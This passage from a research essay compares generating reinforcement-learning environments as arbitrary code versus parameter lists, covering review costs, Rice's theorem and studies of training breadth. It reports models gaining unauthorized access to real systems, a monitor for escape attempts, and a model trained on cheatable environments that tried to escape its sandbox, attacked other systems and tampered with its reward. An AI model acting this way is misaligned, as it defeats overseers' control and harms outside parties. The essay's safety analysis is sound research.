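The figure also applies only to the proposal distribution that the sample came from, and a generator that builds on its archive keeps changing that distribution. OMNI-EPIC starts each new task from an archived one, so an objectionable task that gets past the screen can become the starting point for others. Suppose one of the first 5,000 accepted tasks is unacceptable, and each later batch of 5,000 contains twice as many unacceptable tasks as the batch before. A sample of 3,000 from the first batch has a 40% chance of missing the bad task, in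 which case the designer would put the rate below 0.1%. In the sixth batch, 32 tasks are unacceptable, a rate of 0.64%.

The designer can fix this by drawing and reading new samples, but must continue for as long as the generator runs. A complexity budget, which limits how far each task departs from earlier ones, would slow the drift but not stop it. DiCode's list of achievements needs no sampling, provided that the code enforces the list.

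### Reading the programs

People and models can also review the code itself. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes an overhaul of 731 programming tasks that checked them both by reading them and by running agents on them. A model first read each task's instructions, tests and reference solution without executing anything, and a human auditor checked its findings, which led to flags on 161 tasks. The maintainers then ran several agents on every task and had a model judge whether the agent or the task was at fault for each failure. This flagged 54 tasks, including 39 that the first check had missed, but it missed 146 that the first check had flagged, so neither method could replace the other.

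The maintainers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Rajan reports that this took 404 engineer-hours, or about 33 minutes for each task in the set. At that rate, 30,000 tasks would take one person more than eight years of full-time work. Rajan then attacked 100 of the repaired tasks and found that 23 still accepted a wrong fix.

*NexForge* (2026) describes a system that generates training tasks for agents. Researchers inspected a sample of the tasks by hand and rated five qualities, including clarity and whether the workspace ran. Most tasks scored at least 4 on all five, and none scored below 3 on any. But the ratings didn't directly test whether a task's success check was easy to fool, which can be true even of a clear, complete and working task.

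Automatic reviewers have different weaknesses. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, fixed rules rarely raised false alarms but missed many defects. A single pass by a language model found more defects but also changed more things that weren't broken.

### Rice's theorem

No automatic checker can be perfect for unrestricted code. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly answer a question about program behaviour for every possible program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. For example, a checker can easily find whether a program's text contains the word "reward", but no checker can determine for every program whether it ever rewards the agent for hitting a person.

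An example shows why:

```python
n = 4

def reward():
    global n
    if not is_sum_of_two_primes(n):
        return points_for_hitting_people()
    n = n + 2
    return speed()
```

This environment rewards speed while it works through the even numbers above 2, checking that each is the sum of two primes. If it ever finds an exception, it starts to reward hitting people. Mathematicians have believed since the eighteenth century that there are no exceptions, but nobody has proved it. To determine whether this environment ever rewards hitting people, a checker would have to settle that question. Rice's proof similarly places an arbitrary calculation before the behaviour, so a perfect checker would have to determine whether any given calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing had already proved in 1936 that no general procedure can do this.

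Defenders of generated code have several replies, all of them correct, and each has a price.

Episodes are finite, so an environment that checks one even number per step gets through only 1,000 of them in a 1,000-step episode. If the designer resets the environment's memory each time, it never gets further. With a limit on time and memory, a computer could in principle answer every question about a program. Doing so would take an impossible amount of computation, because what happens depends on the agent's actions. OMNI-EPIC's robot has six actions, so there are about 10⁷⁷⁸ ways to play 1,000 steps. In practice, designers test a tiny fraction of these with whatever agents they have. Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) point out in *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* that a stronger agent reaches situations that random play and weak agents never do, so a flaw may appear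 only after more training.

Designers can restrict the language so that a program can only arrange terrain and choose goals from a list. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to such a language, but the generator can no longer write arbitrary code, and the designers return to a fixed engine.

**A checker can reject any task it cannot decide.** The theorem only rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is always right. But rejecting undecided tasks also discards good ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard reached no verdict on 34.9% of the altered tasks. If a checker left the same share of ordinary tasks undecided, a designer who rejected those tasks would lose more than 10,000 out of 30,000, probably including many of the most unusual programs, which are the reason for using an open-ended generator. This approach also requires a checker that can prove a task sound. SpecGuard can only prove that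 a task is broken, so when it reports no conflict, the designer still has no proof that the task is sound.

Nobody can state precisely what makes a task acceptable, and this is a bigger problem than the theorem, because designers can still use checkers that are slow, limited or overcautious. A perfect program analyser could determine whether an environment ever rewards a collision, but it could not determine whether the environment teaches the agent to manipulate people until somebody defined manipulation in terms of the program's variables.

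### Code compared with neural environments

Despite these difficulties, code is much easier to check than a learned world model. A reviewer can find the line that sets the reward, compare two versions of a program, and rerun an episode exactly.

Karten and colleagues used all of this when they had a language model rewrite existing environments to run faster. They ran the original and the rewrite for 100 episodes with the same random seeds and actions, and compared the observation, the reward and whether the episode had ended at every step. They also trained agents in each version and tested them in the other. All five environments passed these checks.

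For one of them, a simulated running robot, comparing whole episodes wasn't enough. The rewrite was still wrong after 42 rounds of repair, because a mismatch at the end of a long calculation doesn't show which part caused it. When the researchers added tests for the separate parts, the model found its mistakes, such as a force with the wrong sign, and finished in five rounds. A learned world model has no separate parts to test. The training images from Clune's Generative Teaching Network, which people couldn't recognize, are an extreme case of this problem.

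This kind of comparison needs a reference implementation, and a newly invented task doesn't come with one. One of the five environments, a Pokémon card game, had no usable simulator either, so the researchers built a reference version from rules published on the web. The tests show that the fast version matches the reference, but not that the reference implements the rules correctly.

Code may also be better for training. Wang, Xu and colleagues compared agents trained in Agent World Model's programs with agents trained in environments where GPT-5 generated the response to each action. The agents trained in programs had higher overall scores on all three benchmarks at each of the three model sizes tested. The researchers suggest this is because programs keep track of their state more consistently.

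Code is easier to read, compare and test than a neural environment, which is a good reason to prefer it. But a list of parameters is easier still, so this isn't a reason for a designer to choose code over a list.

### Sorting environments by risk

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it had paused training unreleased models in "higher-risk" reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during outside tests. During the pause, the company built a classifier to monitor for attempts to escape from the environments. Any check that runs while the agent learns carries the risk that training will reward the agent for evading it, so the company adjusted the classifier to prevent this.

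A developer can pause its higher-risk environments only if it can identify them. That should be fairly easy when the risk comes from what the agent can access, such as the open internet or hacking tools, because a reviewer can see this in the environment's configuration. It is harder when the risk comes from the behavior the reward reinforces.

Anthropic reports that by the spring of 2026 it was producing environments faster than its review system could vet them, so in April it froze all changes for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including cheating, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and the company says some flawed environments still get past its checks.

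Anthropic also tested the effects of such flaws by training a model on 80 of its own environments that it knew were open to cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other organizations' simulated systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had released, didn't misbehave as much. Because all 80 environments were exploitable, the result doesn't show what 15 bad tasks among 30,000 would do.

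Most of Anthropic's reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review. Waiting for review is workable when environments have owners who can fix them, but much less so when a generator writes new ones faster than anyone can read them.

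## How much breadth training needs

When a generator writes tasks faster than anyone can review them, a developer can avoid the backlog by keeping the encoding narrow, so that the generator sets a short list of parameters instead of writing whole programs. This restriction does little harm if agents learn as well from the narrower tasks. If they learn much less, developers who compete on ability will be tempted to drop it. Several recent studies report large gains for agents trained in environments written as code, but most of them changed other things besides the encoding.

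### Five hundred small applications

Wang, Xu and colleagues built Agent World Model (AWM) because existing environments for tool-using agents are few and similar. Two test suites they cite contain only three and five environments, respectively. Their pipeline starts from the names of 100 popular websites. A language model invents similar applications, and a filter keeps those whose users create, change or delete records, such as shops and customer databases. It also drops near-duplicates and limits the most common categories.

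GPT-5 then writes the tasks, database and tools for each of the 1,000 applications that remain, working backwards from ten user requests. In an online shop, a request might be to cancel an order and refund the customer. The agent can change the database only by calling the tools. An average environment has 35 tools and nearly 2,000 lines of code, and costs about 57 cents to generate.

To set the reward, a generated program compares the database before and after the attempt, and GPT-5 judges the attempt from that comparison and a record of what the agent did. A completed task earns 1 point and a partly completed one earns 0.1. A badly formatted tool call incurs a 1-point penalty and ends the attempt.

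Wang, Xu and colleagues trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 526 of the environments. At each training step, the model tried 64 tasks 16 times each, and training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average for their task. The researchers then tested the models on three outside benchmarks: BFCLv3, which checks whether a model calls functions correctly; τ²-bench, which simulates customer service conversations; and MCP-Universe, which uses real online services. They also tested models trained with EnvScaler, a rival system that wrote 191 environments from existing sets of tasks.

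| Benchmark | Model size (billions of parameters) | Untrained | EnvScaler | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4 | 54.92 | 54.06 | 64.50 |
| | 8 | 53.83 | 36.83 | 65.94 |
| | 14 | 61.25 | not released | 70.18 |
| τ²-bench | 4 | 15.83 | 28.96 | 22.57 |
| | 8 | 26.44 | 39.39 | 33.45 |
| | 14 | 36.69 | not released | 39.03 |
| MCP-Universe | 4 | 6.15 | 4.47 | 6.70 |
| | 8 | 6.70 | 5.59 | 11.17 |
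| | 14 | 8.38 | not released | 12.29 |

AWM's models beat the untrained ones in all nine rows, though not always by much. The MCP-Universe percentages imply a test of 179 tasks, so the smallest model's improvement there is one extra task. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion model gained 26.7 points on the simplest problems but only 1.1 on the hardest.

EnvScaler did better on τ²-bench with far fewer environments. Wang, Xu and colleagues suggest that the tasks it started from may overlap with that benchmark. If so, similarity to the benchmark mattered more than the number of environments, at least in this case.

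The gains also depended heavily on the training method. The main results come from models that were given only a short window of recent steps, both in training and in use. When the researchers gave the smallest model its full history instead, training in the same environments raised its scores barely above the untrained model's, to 55.35 on BFCLv3 and 15.92 on τ²-bench.

Wang, Xu and colleagues also varied the number of environments. Training on 10 environments made the smallest model much worse, training on 100 improved it a great deal, and training on 526 improved it more. They attribute the failure at 10 to overfitting. However, each environment has at most ten tasks, so 10 environments provide at most 100. If the model trained for the full 96 steps, it would have practised each task about 60 times, compared with about twice for the full set. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether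 the model needed more environments or just more tasks.

### Scenes in a game engine

*SimWorld Studio* (2026) describes a system that trains agents to navigate three-dimensional scenes in Unreal Engine 5, a commercial game engine. A coding agent called SimCoder reads a request, such as one for a medieval village street, and writes code that places buildings, roads and objects. A program checks for collisions and floating objects, a vision model compares screenshots with the request, and SimCoder revises the scene in response. SimCoder also writes reusable tools or instructions for fixing recurring faults.

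SimCoder can run any Python code that the engine accepts, but the published experiments use only two kinds of task, set in widely varying scenes. The agent has to reach either a set of coordinates or a type of object. The system picks start and goal points from the engine's map of walkable ground, which guarantees a path between them, and measures success by the agent's distance from the goal.

The agents were language models that learned by writing down lessons from their attempts, without any change to their network weights. On unseen scenes, the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 improved from 20.2% to 26.8% at reaching coordinates and from 22.6% to 31.6% at finding objects. The researchers then kept the training budget at 200 attempts and varied the number of scenes from one to 30. Success rose by 5.5 percentage points. Since the amount of practice didn't change, this result isolates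 the effect of variety better than AWM's curve does.

A separate experiment varied difficulty across eight levels, defined by path length and obstacle density. SimCoder moved to the next level when the agent succeeded often enough. A 9-billion-parameter agent trained this way reached 90% on an external navigation benchmark, compared with 72% for one trained at a constant level and 50% for an untrained one.

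The two experiments used different models and tests, so their gains aren't directly comparable. Still, the larger gain came from adjusting two numbers that a designer had chosen, much as POET adjusts gap width, and a parameter list could support the same adjustment.

### Games from a short prompt

Producing a new environment has become very easy. In *PlayTrain*, Truong, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to write simple two-dimensional games from a short description of each and a standard set of instructions. The model returned each game as a single JavaScript file of a few hundred lines. An automatic test replayed the same random actions in two copies of the game and checked that the pictures were identical. Every game in their experiments passed at the first attempt.

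They generated copies of 24 existing games, including *Breakout*, and could usually create a variant with one more prompt. Some variants only change numbers, such as a version of *Breakout* with smaller bricks and three balls in play. Others change what the player has to do, such as a version of *Flappy Bird* where the bird falls through a hoop instead of flying between obstacles. A parameter list could produce the *Breakout* variant if its designer had included brick size and the number of balls, but it could produce the *Flappy Bird* variant only if somebody had already programmed the hoop.

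Training also takes little compute. On one machine with four graphics processors, agents averaged more than a million steps per second. Twenty people each played eight of the games for 100 seconds, and trained agents matched the human average on six. One agent reached that average on *Flappy Bird* in a million steps, while another needed 81 million on a platform game. Neither of the two learning methods reached the human average on the other two games.

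In *Octax*, Radji, Michel and Piteau (2025) generated games for CHIP-8, a simple virtual machine from the 1970s with 35 instructions and a black-and-white screen of 64 by 32 pixels. They gave Claude Opus 4.1 tutorials and example programs, then asked for a game about shooting targets. A compiler returned errors for the model to correct. The model also wrote the functions that read the score and detect the end of the game. When asked for harder versions, the model added a time limit and later made the targets move. Agents averaged 10, 9 and 8 points on the three versions after the same amount of training.

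These scores show that the model could make a game progressively harder. Truong and colleagues likewise showed that agents can learn the games their system produces. Agents in both studies learned one game at a time, so neither study tested whether practising on many generated games makes an agent better at a new one. The results provide a lot of evidence about what it takes to generate varied games, but almost none about whether that variety helps agents.

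### Number, difficulty and kind

Adding generated environments can help an agent in three ways: there are too many to memorize, some may be closer to the right difficulty, and some may require a kind of skill that the others don't. Only the last depends directly on what the encoding can express, because a short list of parameters can produce millions of courses and adjust their difficulty. The table shows what changed in each experiment.

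| Experiment | Number of environments | Difficulty | Kind of task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWM, 10 to 526 applications | Changed | May have changed | Changed with each new application |
| SimWorld Studio, 1 to 30 scenes | Changed | May have changed | Same |
| SimWorld Studio, eight levels | New scenes at each level | Changed | Same |
| PlayTrain, games and variants | One per agent | Changed | Changed in some variants |
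| Octax, shooting game | One per agent | Changed | Nearly the same |

Of these papers, only AWM trained a single agent on many kinds of task, and its number of environments probably rose with its number of tasks, which would make their effects hard to separate. Enhanced POET's count of solved courses has a similar weakness because the old and new systems differed in more than their encodings.

### Trading number for kind

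The best attempt to separate these effects comes from He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, web browsing and other tool use, and distinguished three ways in which one environment can differ from another:

- **Content.** The agent gets a new problem or starting state, but the tools and rules stay the same.
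- **Structure.** The tools or their behaviour change. For example, a Python tool might remember variables between calls in one environment and forget them in another.
- **World.** The environment is built on a different repository, app or website.

They measured loss as L = −log(success rate) and fitted the curve

L = K · D^(−α) + L∞

D is the number of distinct items of one type, L∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how many items there were, and K is a constant. The exponent α measures how quickly the loss falls toward L∞ as D grows. Doubling D multiplies the part of the loss above L∞ by 2^(−α).

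| What increases | α | Cut in removable loss from doubling it |
|---|---|---|
| Content only | 0.07 | 5% |
| Repeated attempts at the same tasks | 0.11 | 7% |
| Tasks | 0.24 to 0.27 | 15% to 17% |
| Structure | 0.28 | 18% |
| Worlds | 0.44 | 26% |

For the content, task and structure measurements, He and colleagues kept the number of practice attempts nearly constant, so the gains can't come from extra practice. The measured values come from different mixtures of domains. In mathematics and code, where every environment was a version of the same Python tool, the exponent was 0.41 for structure and 0.07 for content alone.

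Another experiment held the number of environments constant and changed only how varied they were. For programming tasks, one group of agents trained on 64 variants of one repository and another on eight variants each of eight repositories. On repositories that neither group had seen, the first group succeeded 18.0% of the time and the second 26.1%. Similar changes helped in web browsing and app use.

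This is good evidence that the kind of training tasks matters as well as the number. It counts against generators that only draw new random seeds, which is roughly what the established curriculum methods did when DiCode's researchers tested them on Craftax. Adding tasks also did little when the agents had few environments to practise in.

The study supports broad training sets, but that breadth doesn't require an encoding that lets a model write anything. All the structures in the mathematics experiments came from an inventory of 384 possible combinations. A designer could write the same choices as a list of settings, such as whether the tool remembers variables and how much text it can print. Eight repositories could likewise be one parameter with eight values. A person would have to collect and check the repositories first, and the generator couldn't add a ninth.

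How much breadth training needs also depends on the test. He and colleagues measured programming skill on unfamiliar repositories, where practice on several repositories ought to help. A company training an agent for one repository might gain much less from that variety. The study used small models and three runs per setting, so the exponents may not hold for the largest systems.

### Where hand-written generators hold up

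In procedural generation, a person writes the rules of a game and a program varies its levels. *DiscoGen* (2026) reports that such generators need only a few configuration variables and have worked well for training agents that can handle new levels, in settings from simple grids to three-dimensional worlds. The new levels normally belong to the same family as the training levels, and a narrow encoding may be enough for an agent that only needs to handle that family. In Craftax, for example, Mitsides and colleagues found that DiCode's wider encoding was no better than the game's ordinary random worlds when DiCode's generator had no information about the agent.

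Hand-written rules can also generate tasks for language models. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (2025) introduces RandomWorld, which uses such rules and a human-designed system of data types to produce practically unlimited tools and tasks. RandomWorld would be a natural comparison for AWM, but Wang, Xu and colleagues compared their agents only with EnvScaler, untrained models and agents trained in simulated environments.

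There are also intermediate designs. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) recommends separating a fixed set of rules, which people or programs can verify, from content that varies. A designer who fixed the rules would keep much of the control that a parameter list provides. He and colleagues' result for content suggests that the gains from varying only the content would be small, but they varied only things like problems and starting states, and a language model might supply richer content. In *AutoEnv* (2025), a model writes a structured design file for each game and another step turns it into code. A designer could restrict what the file may contain, but this would limit the tasks only if the code couldn't add anything else.

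He and colleagues also compared generated environments with existing ones. When a training set was half generated and half real, each of AWM's environments was worth about 0.71 of a real one, so 100 of each were worth about 171 real ones. With the total held constant, training sets with more than about nine generated environments per real one did worse than real environments alone. Generating environments may still be more economical, because a new repository with working tests can be expensive to prepare.

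According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), adding environments helps steadily at first, but the gains soon level off unless the environments also become more varied. *Environment Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection* (2025), another survey, reports that variety also has diminishing returns, and that no single learning method works for every case as variety grows. The learning method may be part of the problem, just as the fixed size of the walkers' networks may have limited Enhanced POET.

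Researchers also lack a good measure of breadth. Li and colleagues consider the evaluation of diversity and complexity under-researched. Program length is a poor substitute. AWM's environments have about three times as much code as EnvScaler's, but EnvScaler's agents were better at customer service.

### Changing only the encoding

A direct comparison would use one language model as the generator, one agent, one compute budget and one test set, and vary only what the generator may write. Craftax would be a good place to run it, since the game already has a hand-written level generator and DiCode already supplies an interface for code. Each version would control a little more than the one before:

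| Version | What the language model controls |
|---|---|
| Parameter list | Values for numbers and options that the researchers chose |
| Layout code | A program that arranges the world, with the game's own rules and rewards |
| Layout and goals | The same program, plus goals assembled from the 67 achievements |
| Whole environment | A program that can also write new rules, rewards and success checks |

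Every version should train on the same number of environments, say 500, and give the generator the same information about the agent. Otherwise a wider encoding might perform better just because its generator had more information.

Matching difficulty is harder. The researchers could have a separate agent try each task repeatedly and keep the tasks it solves 20% to 80% of the time. People would need to review a sample of the successes, because a generated success check might accept cheating. The researchers should also remove broken tasks from every version and report how many they removed, since whole programs will probably fail more often.

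It would help to explain the result if the experiment added a group whose generator can write whole programs but is asked only for tasks that the parameter list could express. If agents trained on these tasks did as well as those trained on the other whole programs, the extra kinds of task contributed nothing. If they did worse, the extra kinds probably helped.

The obvious test, the real Craftax game, favours versions that stay close to it, so the researchers would also need a second test made of different games, written by people who hadn't seen any of the generated tasks. An agent trained on invented rules might do worse in Craftax and better in the other games. Radji and colleagues did 12 training runs for each game, which would be a sensible minimum here because several of the differences in these studies are small.

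If agents trained on the parameter list did about as well on both tests as agents trained on whole environments, a developer would have little reason to give up the list's bound. If layout code or goals from a fixed vocabulary closed most of the gap, the case for a fixed engine would be much stronger. A large advantage for whole environments on the unfamiliar games would mean that narrow encodings reduce agents' ability, and the size of the gap would show by how much. Counting each group's exploits in the same runs would measure the risk of a wider encoding along with the benefit.
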